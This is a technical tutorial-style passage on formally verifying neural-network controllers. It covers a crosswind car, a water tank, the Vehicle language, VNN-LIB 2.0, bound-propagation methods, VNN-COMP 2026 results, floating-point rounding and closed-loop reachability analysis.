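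At the start, position, velocity, wind and reading are all zero, and the first wind shift moves the car by at most 1 unit, so the first two positions are on the road. Whenever the car was on the road at the last two steps, both positions were within 3 units of the centre and both readings within 3.25, so the network property applies and the next position is also within 3 units. By induction, the car stays on the road at every later step.

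The invariant set, expressed in terms of the current state alone, consists of the states with $|p| \le 3$, a sensor error of at most 0.25 and $|p+v+w| < 2$, where $v$ is the velocity and $w$ is the wind speed. The last condition means that the car will be less than 2 units from the centre at the next step if the wind doesn't change, so it will stay within 3 units if the wind shifts by up to 1. The set doesn't bound the velocity or the wind speed individually. After 100 steps the wind may blow at 100 units per step, as long as the car's velocity roughly cancels it.

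The network property is sufficient for safety but not necessary. Suppose both readings are 3.25. A car on the road can produce them only if it is exactly 3 units from the centre, so both errors are 0.25 and together they contribute −0.25. Any value of $c + 2s' - s$ up to 2.25 would then keep the car from crossing the near edge. A network that gives a value of 2 fails the check, although the car would stay on the road.

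### What the model leaves out between steps

The proof covers the car's position at each step. If wind and velocity stay constant during a step, the car moves in a straight line between two positions on the road, so it stays on the road throughout the step. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that differential equations would describe the car better, but they use discrete steps for simplicity.

A gust between two steps can break the requirement without showing in the car's positions at those steps. Suppose the car is 2.9 units from the centre at two consecutive steps. If the wind is 1 unit per step above its average for the first half of the interval and 1 below for the second half, the car drifts out to 3.4 units and back. To allow for gusts of this size, the positions at the steps must stay within 2.5 units. The network property then covers readings of up to 2.75, and the property's limit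 falls from 1.25 to 0.75.

The model also treats the car as a single point. A car 2 units wide must keep its centre within 2 units of the middle of the road, which reduces the limit from 1.25 to 0.25. Allowing for the gusts as well would leave the controller no margin.

Steering in the model is also unlimited and instantaneous. If the readings jump from −3.25 to 3.25, the network must immediately change the velocity by at least 8.5 units per step. In a real car, the change takes time. A change of −3 that builds up evenly over a step moves the car by only 1.5 units in that step, so the formula for the next position would be different.

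### Writing the property in physical units

Networks usually receive scaled inputs, because they train better on numbers of similar size. In the car example in *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025), positions are in metres, and the software converts a reading $x$ to $(x+4)/8$ before passing it to the network. The system proof uses metres, but a verifier works only with the scaled numbers. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect the two.

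If an engineer writes the verifier's query by hand and forgets the scaling, the query lets each network input range from −3.25 to 3.25, which corresponds to positions from −30 to 22 metres. It also applies the formula $c + 2s' - s$ to the scaled inputs. A network whose output is the previous scaled input minus twice the current one passes this check. But after two accurate readings of 3 metres, both scaled inputs are 0.875 and the network changes the velocity by only −0.875. If the wind then shifts by 1, the car ends up 3.125 metres from the centre, off the road. The same query would reject a network that cancels the predicted position exactly.

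Vehicle is a language and compiler that avoids this mistake. The engineer writes the property in physical units and includes the scaling in the specification. Without type declarations, the core of the car's specification is:

```
normalise x = foreach i . (x ! i + 4) / 8

inRange x = forall i . -3.25 <= x ! i <= 3.25

@property
safe = forall x . inRange x =>
  -1.25 < controller (normalise x) ! 0
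          + 2 * (x ! 0) - x ! 1 < 1.25
```

Here `x ! 0` is the current reading and `x ! 1` is the previous one. Someone who knows about cars but not about networks can check these lines. The compiler also checks the number of inputs and outputs, so it rejects a specification that refers to a third reading.

Vehicle uses this one text to generate code for three purposes. For training, it produces a loss function that measures how badly the network violates the property. For example, after readings of 1 and 2, an output of −1 gives a value of 2, which exceeds the limit of 1.25 by 0.75. One of the available translations turns this excess into a penalty. Training reduces the penalty but does not guarantee that the trained network has the property.

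For verification, the compiler converts everything to scaled inputs $x_0$ and $x_1$, each between 0.09375 and 0.90625. With $y_0$ as the output, the property fails if some inputs give either

$$y_0 + 16x_0 - 8x_1 \ge 5.25 \quad\text{or}\quad y_0 + 16x_0 - 8x_1 \le 2.75.$$

Vehicle uses a verifier called Marabou to search for each kind of violation. If Marabou proves that neither exists, the network has the property. If it finds one, Vehicle converts the inputs that cause it back to metres.

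For the system proof, Vehicle exports the property to a theorem prover, where the network appears as a function with unknown contents. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) used this approach with a network of more than 20,000 nodes in the first published version, *Vehicle*. They call that size overkill for the problem, but it shows that the system proof does not become harder as the network grows.

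Vehicle can verify only the properties that its underlying verifier supports. Marabou requires linear constraints, and the conditions for the crosswind car and the tank are linear. The braking condition contains the square of the speed, so Vehicle would reject it with an error message that locates the nonlinear term. Verifiers for nonlinear constraints exist, but Daggitt and colleagues have not yet been able to connect them to Vehicle because those verifiers do not support the new version of VNN-LIB, the common query format.

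Discrete inputs can cause false alarms. If a network receives 0 for a closed valve and 1 for an open one, the usual query allows every number in between, because listing the separate cases makes verification slower. A counterexample with a valve input of 0.97 may be a false alarm, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out for yes-or-no inputs generally.

### VNN-LIB

Verifiers used to define their own input formats, so an engineer who wanted to try a second tool had to rewrite the query. VNN-LIB is a common format for these queries. A VNN-LIB file contains only conditions on inputs and outputs. The network is in a separate file, normally in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) format, which deployed software can also run.

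Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) wrote *VNN-LIB 2.0* to close serious gaps in the first version. That version had no formal grammar, so tools accepted incompatible variants of the language. It could not refer to more than one network. It also did not formally define what a query means, or specify whether a query was about exact real numbers or the rounded numbers that computers use. Files could also become very long. Cordeiro and colleagues report that one property that takes a single line of mathematics fills a couple of thousand lines for an image network with 792 inputs.

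Version 2.0 names each network and declares the shape and number type of its inputs and outputs. After a line with the version number, one of the two queries for the car could look like this:

```
(declare-network steer
  (declare-input  x float32 [2])
  (declare-output y float32 [1]))
(assert (and (>= x[0] 0.09375) (<= x[0] 0.90625)))
(assert (and (>= x[1] 0.09375) (<= x[1] 0.90625)))
(assert (>= (+ y[0] (* 16.0 x[0]) (* -8.0 x[1])) 5.25))
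```

A query can now also include several networks or two copies of the same one, which lets users state comparisons such as monotonicity. With the first version, users had to merge the networks into one file before verification, so the file they verified was not the one they deployed.

As in the first version, a query contains no "for all", no plant and no time. Some tools have difficulty with the last assertion above because it combines inputs and outputs. In 2022, Daggitt and colleagues chose Marabou partly because verifiers that compute output ranges could not handle such conditions.

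ONNX is another weak point, because it has no formal definition of what a network file computes. Cordeiro and colleagues note, for example, that its documentation describes convolution, a common network operation, in a single sentence with no formula. Roy and colleagues therefore list what any network format must define, and give queries a precise meaning in terms of those definitions. The definitions are still missing for ONNX. A working group formed in 2024 is preparing them for part of the format, but had announced no release date by 2026.

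Verifiers also have to support the new version. In *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (2025), Daggitt announced ready-made libraries for reading the files and planned to have a team of students help upgrade existing tools.

### The car in four theorem provers

In 2026, Daggitt and colleagues proved the car's safety in four theorem provers, using properties exported by Vehicle. The proofs use the same induction, but the provers differ in their mathematical libraries and in how they receive the network property.

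| | Agda | Rocq | Isabelle/HOL | Imandra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | fractions | real numbers | real numbers | real numbers |
| Library for calculus | missing | extensive | largely present | missing |
| Network property | statement checked against stored result | axiom | assumption of a named context | axiom |
| Listed support for stored results | yes | yes | no | no |

Agda suits the car because the model uses only sums and multiples. But the Agda export represents real numbers as fractions, which is valid only if the network does not use functions such as tanh, whose values are generally not fractions. Rocq has the libraries for exponentials and derivatives that Daggitt and colleagues needed for a proof about drug dosing. Imandra, a commercial system, can run every definition as a program, but its standard libraries lack exponentials, limits and derivatives. Isabelle/HOL already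 had a library for tensors, the arrays of numbers that networks take as input, while the other three needed new ones.

Isabelle/HOL also handles the network property most cautiously. The exported file defines a context that assumes some controller has the property, and the safety theorem holds within that context, so an engineer can see that the theorem depends on the assumption. An axiom would instead apply everywhere, and if a faulty export produced one that no function could satisfy, the prover would accept a proof of any statement.

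An Agda user may recheck a proof several times a minute, but verifying a large network can take hours. Vehicle therefore saves the verifier's answer with a hash, a short code computed from the network file. If someone retrains the network and replaces the file, the hash no longer matches and the Agda proof fails. The comparison in the 2026 paper lists the same support for Rocq, but the printed Rocq file contains a plain axiom with no visible check.

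### What remains trusted

The theorem prover checks that the car's safety follows from the equations and the network property, but it cannot check that the equations describe a real car or that the wind shifts by at most 1 unit per step. Those assumptions need the same kinds of evidence as the tank's inflow range.

The provers take the network property from Marabou, so if a bug makes Marabou miss a violation, all four provers will accept a false statement. Marabou can output a proof of its answer for a separate program to check. Researchers have built such a checker in Imandra and proved it sound. It uses exact arithmetic, which makes it slower, and Vehicle does not use the checker yet.

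An engineer also has to trust the Vehicle compiler. By 2025, Daggitt and colleagues had proved in Agda that the training loss and the verifier queries are faithful to the specification, but they had not proved this for the exported theorem-prover code. The 2026 paper adds a short argument for one step of the export, assuming that several other parts of the compiler are correct. Its printed definition of that step translates "implies" as "or" for Boolean values. This is probably a misprint, but it is a good reason to read the exported property before using it. The scaling is also worth checking, because the specification printed in the paper's main text omits it while the generated files include it.

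Finally, the network in the car has to match the network in the proof. Marabou treats the network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds each operation. Cordeiro and colleagues describe how researchers found violations in the rounded versions of networks that verifiers had proved safe. The result can also change with the hardware, because a rounded sum depends on the order of its terms, and parallel processors and optimising software may change that order.

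A margin can allow for these differences if the engineer knows how large they are. If rounding changes the car controller's output by at most 0.01, verifying the property with a limit of 1.24 instead of 1.25 also covers the deployed network. Comparing the two versions on many inputs gives an estimate of the difference, but a guarantee needs an upper bound on the rounding error for all inputs.

The hash covers only the network file. It does not show that the car loads that file, or that the car's software scales the readings as the specification assumes. If the software divides by 10 instead of 8, the verified network receives the wrong inputs even though every proof still passes.

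## Checking the network on its own

The network property for the tank has to hold at every water level from 1 to 3 m, so a network verifier has to compute with ranges of inputs rather than single values. The verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It reports that the condition holds throughout the region, produces a counterexample, or stops without an answer.

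A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proven holds. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it settles every query of the kind it accepts. Incomplete algorithms are typically still sound, according to *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*. A sound but incomplete verifier may reach no verdict on a safe network, but it never reports an unsafe one as safe.

### Intervals

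A controller with two neurons and invented numbers is small enough to verify by hand:

$$u = 0.02 + 0.03\,a_1 - 0.03\,a_2, \qquad a_1 = \max(0,\,h-1), \quad a_2 = \max(0,\,h-2.5).$$

The function $\max(0,\cdot)$, known as ReLU, is a common choice for the neurons of a network. The outflow $u$ rises from 0.02 m³/s at a level of 1 m to 0.065 at 2.5 m and stays there. The tank's action limits for readings every 20 seconds are

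$$0.1h - 0.24 \;\le\; u \;\le\; 0.1h - 0.08.$$

Interval bound propagation computes lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value in turn. For levels from 1 to 3 m, $a_1$ lies between 0 and 2 and $a_2$ between 0 and 0.5, so $u$ lies between 0.005 and 0.08. These bounds prove neither limit, because the pump must remove at least 0.06 m³/s at 3 m and at most 0.02 m³/s at 1 m. The true range of $u$ is 0.02 to 0.065. The computed range is wider because it combines the smallest $a_1$, which occurs at 1 m, with the largest $a_2$, which occurs at 3 m.

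Narrower ranges reduce this error. For levels from 2.9 to 3 m, the intervals give an outflow between 0.062 and 0.068, which proves the lower limit there. A program can find suitable ranges by halving any range that fails. For the lower limit it needs five:

| Levels (m) | Computed outflow (m³/s) | Strictest lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.02 to 0.05 | −0.04 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 0.05 to 0.065 | 0.01 |
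| 2.5 to 2.75 | 0.0575 to 0.0725 | 0.035 |
| 2.75 to 2.875 | 0.06125 to 0.06875 | 0.0475 |
| 2.875 to 3 | 0.06125 to 0.06875 | 0.06 |

The same procedure never finishes for the upper limit. At 1 m the outflow is exactly 0.02, equal to the limit. Any range that starts at 1 m also contains higher levels with a larger outflow, and the procedure compares that larger outflow with the limit at 1 m. After 20 halvings, the range next to 1 m is 2 micrometres wide and still undecided.

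### Linear bounds

The remedy is to keep $h$ as a symbol, so that the program compares the outflow and the limit at the same level. From 1 m upwards, $a_1$ is exactly $h-1$, and $a_2$ is never negative. The outflow is therefore at most $0.02 + 0.03(h-1)$, and the margin to the upper limit is at least

$$(0.1h - 0.08) - 0.02 - 0.03(h-1) = 0.07(h-1).$$

This is zero at 1 m and positive above it, which proves the upper limit for the whole range without any splitting.

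Checking the lower limit requires an upper bound on $a_2$. Between 1 and 3 m the graph of $a_2$ is flat and then rises to 0.5, so it lies on or below the straight line from 0 at 1 m to 0.5 at 3 m. Therefore $a_2 \le 0.25(h-1)$, and the margin to the lower limit is at least $0.16 - 0.0775(h-1)$. This bound is smallest at 3 m, where it equals 0.005, so the lower limit also holds everywhere.

For a network with many layers, linear bound propagation usually works backwards. The program writes the margin as a linear expression in the last layer's neurons, then replaces each neuron with a linear upper or lower bound, depending on the sign of its coefficient. It repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain. The smallest value of a linear expression over a box of inputs is easy to compute, and the calculation is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly.

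When the input $z$ of a neuron $\max(0,z)$ can have either sign, $\alpha z$ is a valid lower bound on its output for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In the tank, $\alpha = 0$ gives the proof above. With $\alpha = 1$, the bound on the outflow becomes a constant 0.065, which exceeds the upper limit at every level below 1.45 m. The verifier α,β-CROWN therefore adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to make the margin as large as it can. Every allowed slope gives a valid bound, so any proof found this way is valid, although a poor slope can cause the verifier to miss one.

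Other tools use sets that preserve the same dependence on the input. CORA and PyRAT propagate zonotopes through the layers. NNV and nnenum use star sets, which describe the possible values with linear constraints and can represent a ReLU network's outputs exactly if the tool splits the sets often enough.

### Exact encodings and branch and bound

A mixed-integer program represents each neuron exactly. Suppose $a = \max(0,z)$, and earlier bounds show that $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $m > 0$. The encoding adds a variable $d$ that may only be 0 or 1:

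$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a \le m\,d, \qquad a \le z - l\,(1-d).$$

The constraints force $a = 0$ when $d = 0$ and $a = z$ when $d = 1$. A solver finds the smallest margin over all inputs and all values of $d$. For the tank, this margin is 0.005 at 3 m for the lower limit and 0 at 1 m for the upper limit. If $d$ can take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program, and the constraints on $a_2$ reduce to the line $0.25(h-1)$ from the previous calculation.

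Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers search directly for a violation. They combine true-or-false choices, here whether each neuron is active, with arithmetic on the inputs. In the tank, only $a_2$ can be either active or inactive. When it is inactive, the level is at most 2.5 m, but violating the lower limit would require a level above 3.29 m. When it is active, violating that limit would require a level above 3.05 m, which is outside the range. Violating the upper limit leads to similar contradictions, so no violation exists. When the solver NeuralSAT reaches a contradiction, it records which choices caused it so it can skip other combinations containing the same choices.

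The query for a violation of the upper limit needs a strict inequality, $u > 0.1h - 0.08$, because $u$ equals the limit at a level of 1 m, which is allowed. If the engineer writes "≥" instead, the tool will correctly return that level as a solution, and the engineer will mistake it for a counterexample.

A network with $n$ undecided neurons can have up to $2^n$ combinations of active and inactive neurons. Verification is NP-complete for the most common networks and properties, so no known method is fast in every case. Branch and bound avoids checking most of the combinations. The program first computes a bound that is quick to compute over the whole region. If that bound does not prove the property, the program splits the region, discards the parts where a new bound proves the property, and splits the rest again. It can split the input range, as in the table above, or on whether a neuron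 is active. Splitting inputs often suits controllers with a few measurements, but an image has thousands of inputs, so verifiers of image networks often split on neurons instead. α,β-CROWN combines neuron splits with linear bounds and passes some smaller networks to a mixed-integer solver.

A designer can make the search easier by leaving a margin. If the constant in the tank's controller is 0.019 instead of 0.02, the outflow at 1 m is 0.001 m³/s below the limit. Plain intervals then prove the upper limit with seven ranges, and the check of the lower limit still passes.

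If the property is false, the search should end in a counterexample. The limits used so far assume a perfect level sensor. With a sensor error of up to 0.05 m, the upper limit on outflow at a reading $z$ falls to $0.1z - 0.085$. A reading of 1.05 m is then a counterexample for the original controller, because the limit is 0.02 m³/s and the outflow is 0.0215 m³/s. If the true level is 1 m and the inflow stays at 0.02 m³/s, the water level ends the interval 1.5 cm below its lower bound.

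### Capacity in the 2026 competition

Since 2020, developers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, 24 of them in the main track. A tool earns 10 points for each correct verdict and loses 150 for each incorrect one. The last two columns of this table cover the benchmarks closest to action limits.

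| Tool | Main-track queries settled (of 3,373) | Penalised answers | Linear limits (of 60) | Nonlinear cruise control (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | 60 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 | 60 | 49 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 | 60 | 49 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | 60 | no result listed |
| NNV | 1,991 | 0 | 60 | 19 |
| n2v | 1,677 | 0 | 54 | 39 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | 15 | no result listed |

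The networks in the LinearizeNN benchmark steer an aircraft along a taxiway, and their output must stay between two linear functions of the input, the same form as the tank's property. Two of the four inputs describe the aircraft's position and heading, and the other two represent changes in the camera image. Although the networks have about 203,000 parameters, nine tools settled all 60 queries. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that computes linear bounds without splitting, proved only 14 of the 59 true properties. Most of the properties needed splitting, although the tank's two neurons did not.

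Tools for checking small networks have improved greatly. An older benchmark, ACAS Xu, consists of 186 queries about 45 aircraft networks with 300 neurons each. When researchers introduced it, some queries took days and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186, and PyRAT proved each of the first 46 in less than three seconds.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image network with 138 million parameters. Another benchmark, on the stability of a drone controller, has only 275 parameters and six inputs, yet only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its 68 true properties. PyRAT and NNV found some counterexamples but no proofs. Proving that a controller is safe throughout its operating region can be much harder than proving the usual image property, which covers small changes to one picture.

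The overall ranking is also a poor guide to which tool will suit a particular controller. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 main-track benchmarks, alone or with others, and in some of them removed queries that simpler methods could already solve. Teams may also tune their settings for each benchmark. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that each verifier solves queries that others cannot, so a second tool is worth trying when a query times out.

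A tool that claims a violation must supply an input, which the organisers run through the network. They have no such check for proofs, so a false proof loses points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of image networks, ACT reported all 200 properties as proven, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's creators had removed most queries with known counterexamples and warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten penalised answers elsewhere, so its 200 proofs need independent confirmation.

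SobolBox shows the same problem more clearly. It samples the network's outputs and reports a property as proven if the sampled range contains no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as unsound, yet SobolBox gave the right answer on all 60 LinearizeNN queries. Vibecheck, the runner-up, is mostly the work of Claude Code, an AI coding assistant that two researchers directed over two months. It received no penalties, which is good evidence that its code is correct but not a proof. Ladner and colleagues say that, in the longer term, the competition will need proofs that a separate program can check.

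### Limits that are not linear

The tank's limits are linear in the level and the outflow, which is the form most verifiers are built for. The braking condition is nonlinear because the term $(v+aT)^2$ contains the square of the speed and the product of the speed and the chosen acceleration.

Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, the common query format, can express such terms directly. The tools that settled queries in the 2026 competition's nonlinear cruise-control benchmark were α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT, n2v and NNV. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of this benchmark, so the results do not show which kinds of nonlinear formula each tool handles.

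α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the 50 properties and found counterexamples to the other 16, but Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 counterexamples, so at least one property counts as both proven and violated. The scoring rules allow this if the counterexample satisfies the output condition only to within 0.0001. Such a counterexample earns points but does not count against another tool's proof. For the tank, an error of 0.0001 m³/s in the outflow changes the level by 1 mm in 20 seconds, so an engineer could settle such a dispute by adding a small margin and rerunning the query.

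If a tool doesn't support nonlinear queries, engineers can build the formula into the network. They add layers that compute the margin of the braking condition from the inputs and the network's output, then use the verifier to show that this margin is never negative. A benchmark on power grids uses this method for formulas with squares, sines and cosines. The verifier still has to support those functions inside a network. On this benchmark, α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 queries and Vibecheck settled 66, but PyRAT settled only 40.

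A verifier limited to linear conditions can still prove the braking condition if the engineer replaces the square by straight lines. Let $s = v + aT$ be the speed at the end of the interval. For $s$ between $s_1$ and $s_2$,

$$s^2 \;\le\; (s_1+s_2)\,s - s_1 s_2,$$

and the right-hand side is too large by at most $(s_2-s_1)^2/4$. With ranges 1 m/s wide and braking of 5 m/s², the new condition demands at most 2.5 cm more gap than the original. Speeds up to 20 m/s need 20 queries, each with a condition that is linear in the gap, the speed and the acceleration.

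However, a car whose gap equals its stopping distance satisfies the original condition only if it brakes fully, and the stricter condition may then have no solution. The designer therefore needs an invariant set with some reserve. If the set assumes braking of 4 m/s² and the car can brake at 5 m/s², one interval of full braking from 20 m/s leaves the gap about half a metre longer than the set requires. The reserve shrinks at low speeds, so the ranges must be narrower there.

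### From real numbers to deployed code

Most network verifiers, such as Marabou, treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although the deployed code rounds. The verifier's own calculations may round too. According to its developers, PyRAT accounts for its own rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. This makes its proof reliable for exact arithmetic, but the controller's code may still compute something slightly different.

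*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with SoftSign, the function $x/(1+|x|)$. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as $x$ grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at 15 to 0.93749994 at 15.00000286. The denominator should be 16.00000286 but rounds to 16.00000381, which makes the quotient too small. A proof for exact arithmetic that relies on SoftSign never decreasing would therefore not hold for the program.

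Software verifiers could close this gap, because they analyse the C code itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 programs, from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each program contains a property, which should hold in 450 programs and fail in 462. For functions of one variable, they established whether the property holds by trying every possible 32-bit input. They built other networks so that they knew the answer in advance. Each tool had 900 seconds of processor time per program.

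On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11 per cent of the programs and an incorrect one on 3 per cent.

| Software verifier | Correct | Incorrect | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |

All of CBMC's and Pinaka's errors were false alarms. PeSCo made the more dangerous mistake of declaring ten faulty programs safe. ESBMC made no errors. All the researchers are involved in developing ESBMC, but they ran the version from an earlier competition without changes.

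Size was the main obstacle. The average tool gave correct verdicts on 42 per cent of the programs with a single small layer, but on 3 per cent of those with reinforcement-learning controllers. These controllers have two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons, a realistic size for controlling a plant. CBMC gave correct verdicts on 80 of the 296 controller programs, and the other seven tools gave none.

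Calls to the standard mathematical library caused many of the false alarms, because the tools lacked the library's code for functions such as the exponential. Manino and colleagues supplied the source code of one such library, which eliminated nearly all of CBMC's and Pinaka's incorrect verdicts on programs with these calls. But PeSCo and CPAChecker then gave more verdicts, most of them incorrect. Newer versions of a tool are not always better. ESBMC's 2025 version gave 231 correct verdicts and ten incorrect ones, while its 2026 version gave 114 correct and none incorrect.

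Counterexamples are easier to confirm in code than proofs, because anyone can run the program on them. The study includes controllers and other networks from an earlier VNN-COMP, translated into C. For 206 of 208 properties that real-number verifiers had found violated, at least one counterexample also worked in the C program. The properties labelled safe here have weaker support, since their labels come from the real-number verifiers.

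Counting the operations by hand shows that the rounding error in the tank's controller is below $2 \times 10^{-8}$ m³/s in 32-bit arithmetic. The version with the constant 0.019 has margins of at least 0.001, so rounding cannot make it break either limit. The original version has no margin at 1 m. In 64-bit arithmetic, the nearest available number to 0.02 is larger by about $4 \times 10^{-19}$, so the stored controller violates the upper limit. This has no effect on a real tank, but it can make an exact check fail.

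If the controller has a single input, you can also test the deployed code on every possible reading. There are 12,582,913 different 32-bit floating-point numbers from 1 to 3, and a computer that runs the controller ten million times a second can test them all in less than two seconds. Testing every pair of values for two such inputs would take about half a year, but many sensors report far fewer distinct values. Two sensors that each report one of 4,096 values produce only 16.8 million pairs, which the same computer can test in about two seconds.

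## Checking the network and the plant together

To use a network property, an engineer first has to find, usually by hand, one that keeps the plant safe. That may be impractical for a quadrotor with twelve state variables. Closed-loop reachability skips this step. A program starts from the set of all allowed starting states and computes reachable sets, one sampling interval after another. The reachable set at a given time contains every state that the network and the plant together can be in at that time. Programs can rarely compute this set exactly for nonlinear plants, so they compute an enclosure, which is a larger set that contains it.

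### One interval at a time

Each round of the calculation covers one sampling interval:

1. Enclose all the states the system may be in at the reading.
2. Bound the network's actions on that set, using the same methods as for a network on its own.
3. Enclose the plant's motion over the whole interval, for every action in that range and every allowed environment behaviour.
4. Check that the enclosure lies within the bound. If it does, take the states at the end of the interval as the starting set for the next round.

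A failure in step 4 may be a false alarm, caused by an enclosure that is too large.

The water tank with its two-neuron controller shows how an enclosure becomes too large. For levels $h$ between 1 and 2.5 m, the controller's outflow is $0.03h - 0.01$ m³/s. Suppose the inflow is steady at 0.04 m³/s and the level starts between 1.6 and 1.8 m. The outflow is then between 0.038 and 0.044 m³/s, so over 20 seconds the level changes by between −4 and +2 cm. Adding this to the starting range gives an enclosure of 1.56 to 1.82 m.

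The computed range is now 26 cm wide instead of 20, although the true range has shrunk to 14 cm. The calculation combined the lowest level, 1.6 m, with the strongest outflow, which the controller uses only at 1.8 m. Substituting the controller's formula into the plant's equation keeps the two together:

$$h' = h + 10\,\big(0.04 - (0.03h - 0.01)\big) = 0.7h + 0.5.$$

| Intervals | Level without the link (m) | Level with the link (m) |
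|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 to 1.80 | 1.60 to 1.80 |
| 1 | 1.56 to 1.82 | 1.62 to 1.76 |
| 4 | 1.39 to 1.96 | 1.65 to 1.70 |
| 8 | 0.85 to 2.48 | 1.66 to 1.67 |

Without the link, the range grows by 30 per cent in every interval. After eight intervals it crosses the lower bound of 1 m, and the program raises a false alarm even though the tank's level is almost constant. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019) warned in *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* that simply connecting a network tool to a plant tool causes severe overestimation. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes the same problem in several early methods.

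With two or more state variables, the shape of the enclosure causes further growth, called the wrapping effect. Suppose a plant rotates its state by 45 degrees in each interval. The true set of states stays the same size, but if a program encloses it in a box aligned with the axes after each interval, the box becomes about 1.4 times as wide each time and 16 times as wide after a full turn.

### Keeping the link

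A Taylor model, a polynomial with an error band, preserves the dependence between the outflow and the level if the polynomial is written in terms of the starting state. For the tank, the starting level is $1.7 + 0.1\lambda$, where $\lambda$ ranges from −1 to 1. The outflow is then $0.041 + 0.003\lambda$, and the level at the next reading is $1.69 + 0.07\lambda$. Part of the uncertainty cancels because the starting level and the outflow depend on the same $\lambda$.

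The error band covers the polynomial's approximation error. The controller's outflow rises between 2.4 and 2.5 m and is constant from 2.5 to 2.6 m. The straight line $0.06425 + 0.015\,(h-2.5)$ matches it to within 0.00075 m³/s, which adds an error of up to 7.5 mm to the level at the next reading. If the program treats this error as a plain interval, the error grows to about 10 mm by the reading after that. If the program gives the error its own symbol, it shrinks to about 5 mm, because the controller corrects it like any other deviation. *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022) describes POLAR, a tool that uses such symbolic remainders to avoid the wrapping effect.

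Polynomial zonotopes serve the same purpose. Ordinary zonotopes always have flat sides, but polynomial zonotopes also allow powers and products of the coefficients, so they can describe a curved set exactly. For example, they can represent the arc of points $(\lambda, \lambda^2)$, whereas an ordinary zonotope would have to include the space around it.

Verifiers built for networks can keep the link too. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) treats one step of the controller and the plant as a single function and bounds its output, which keeps the link within that step. But if the verifier reduces the result to a box before the next step, it loses the connections between variables and between steps. CLIPPER, the program in *Closing the Loop*, first makes a quick pass with boxes to find each variable's rough range. It then computes linear bounds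 in terms of the starting state and the error symbols of all earlier steps.

Splitting the starting set is a cruder remedy that works with any method. If the program divides the tank's starting range into ten pieces of 2 cm and ignores the link, each piece still grows by 30 per cent per interval, but after eight intervals the pieces together cover about 17 cm instead of 163 cm. Using ten times as many pieces delays the alarm by about nine intervals. With four state variables, ten pieces per variable require 10,000 separate calculations. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tries to reduce this burden by combining the forward calculation with a backward one, which starts from a target set and finds the states that lead there.

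### From a fixed horizon to all time

After $n$ rounds without a failure, the guarantee covers only the first $n$ intervals. It extends to all future intervals if an enclosure falls entirely inside an earlier one, because from then on the system can only repeat behavior the program has already checked.

If the tank's inflow again varies freely between 0.02 and 0.06 m³/s, a level that starts between 1.6 and 1.8 m lies between 1.42 and 1.96 m after one interval and between 1.29 and 2.07 m after two. The range keeps growing towards 1 to 2.33 m, so no later set fits inside an earlier one, although the tank is safe. Starting with the whole permitted range solves this. Levels from 1 to 3 m lead to levels from 1 to 2.95 m, so one round is enough to prove that the permitted range is an invariant set and that the level stays within it forever.

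Containment can also fail because of the choice of variables. In the crosswind example, the range of possible wind speeds widens with every step, so a set that includes the wind speed grows forever. An engineer can avoid this by using the car's last two positions as the state instead.

### Compared with a network property

Daggitt and colleagues prefer the network property to coupled reachability. They argue that coupled reachability usually gives guarantees only for a bounded time, that it slows down sharply as the system or the horizon grows, and that it would not prove the crosswind car safe. These criticisms are fair for the tools as people normally use them, but the tank and the change of variables show that the time limit is not inherent.

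Using a network property requires finding an invariant set and proving the system theorem, which can be laborious, as it was for Kabra's train. A reachability tool instead takes the equations, the network and a starting set as input, but its users still have to tune the accuracy settings and the splitting for each problem, and rerun the whole calculation after retraining the network.

Verifiers can check properties of very large networks, but the system proofs that rely on such properties cover plants with only a few state variables. Reachability tools have handled plants with twelve state variables, for which a person would struggle to find an invariant set, but with networks of fewer than a thousand neurons.

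The time limit matters less when the task is short. A spacecraft's approach to a docking port ends after a fixed time, so the engineer only needs a guarantee for that time. For a tank that runs all year, the engineer can combine the two routes by proposing an invariant set and having the program check it over one interval.

### The 2026 competition

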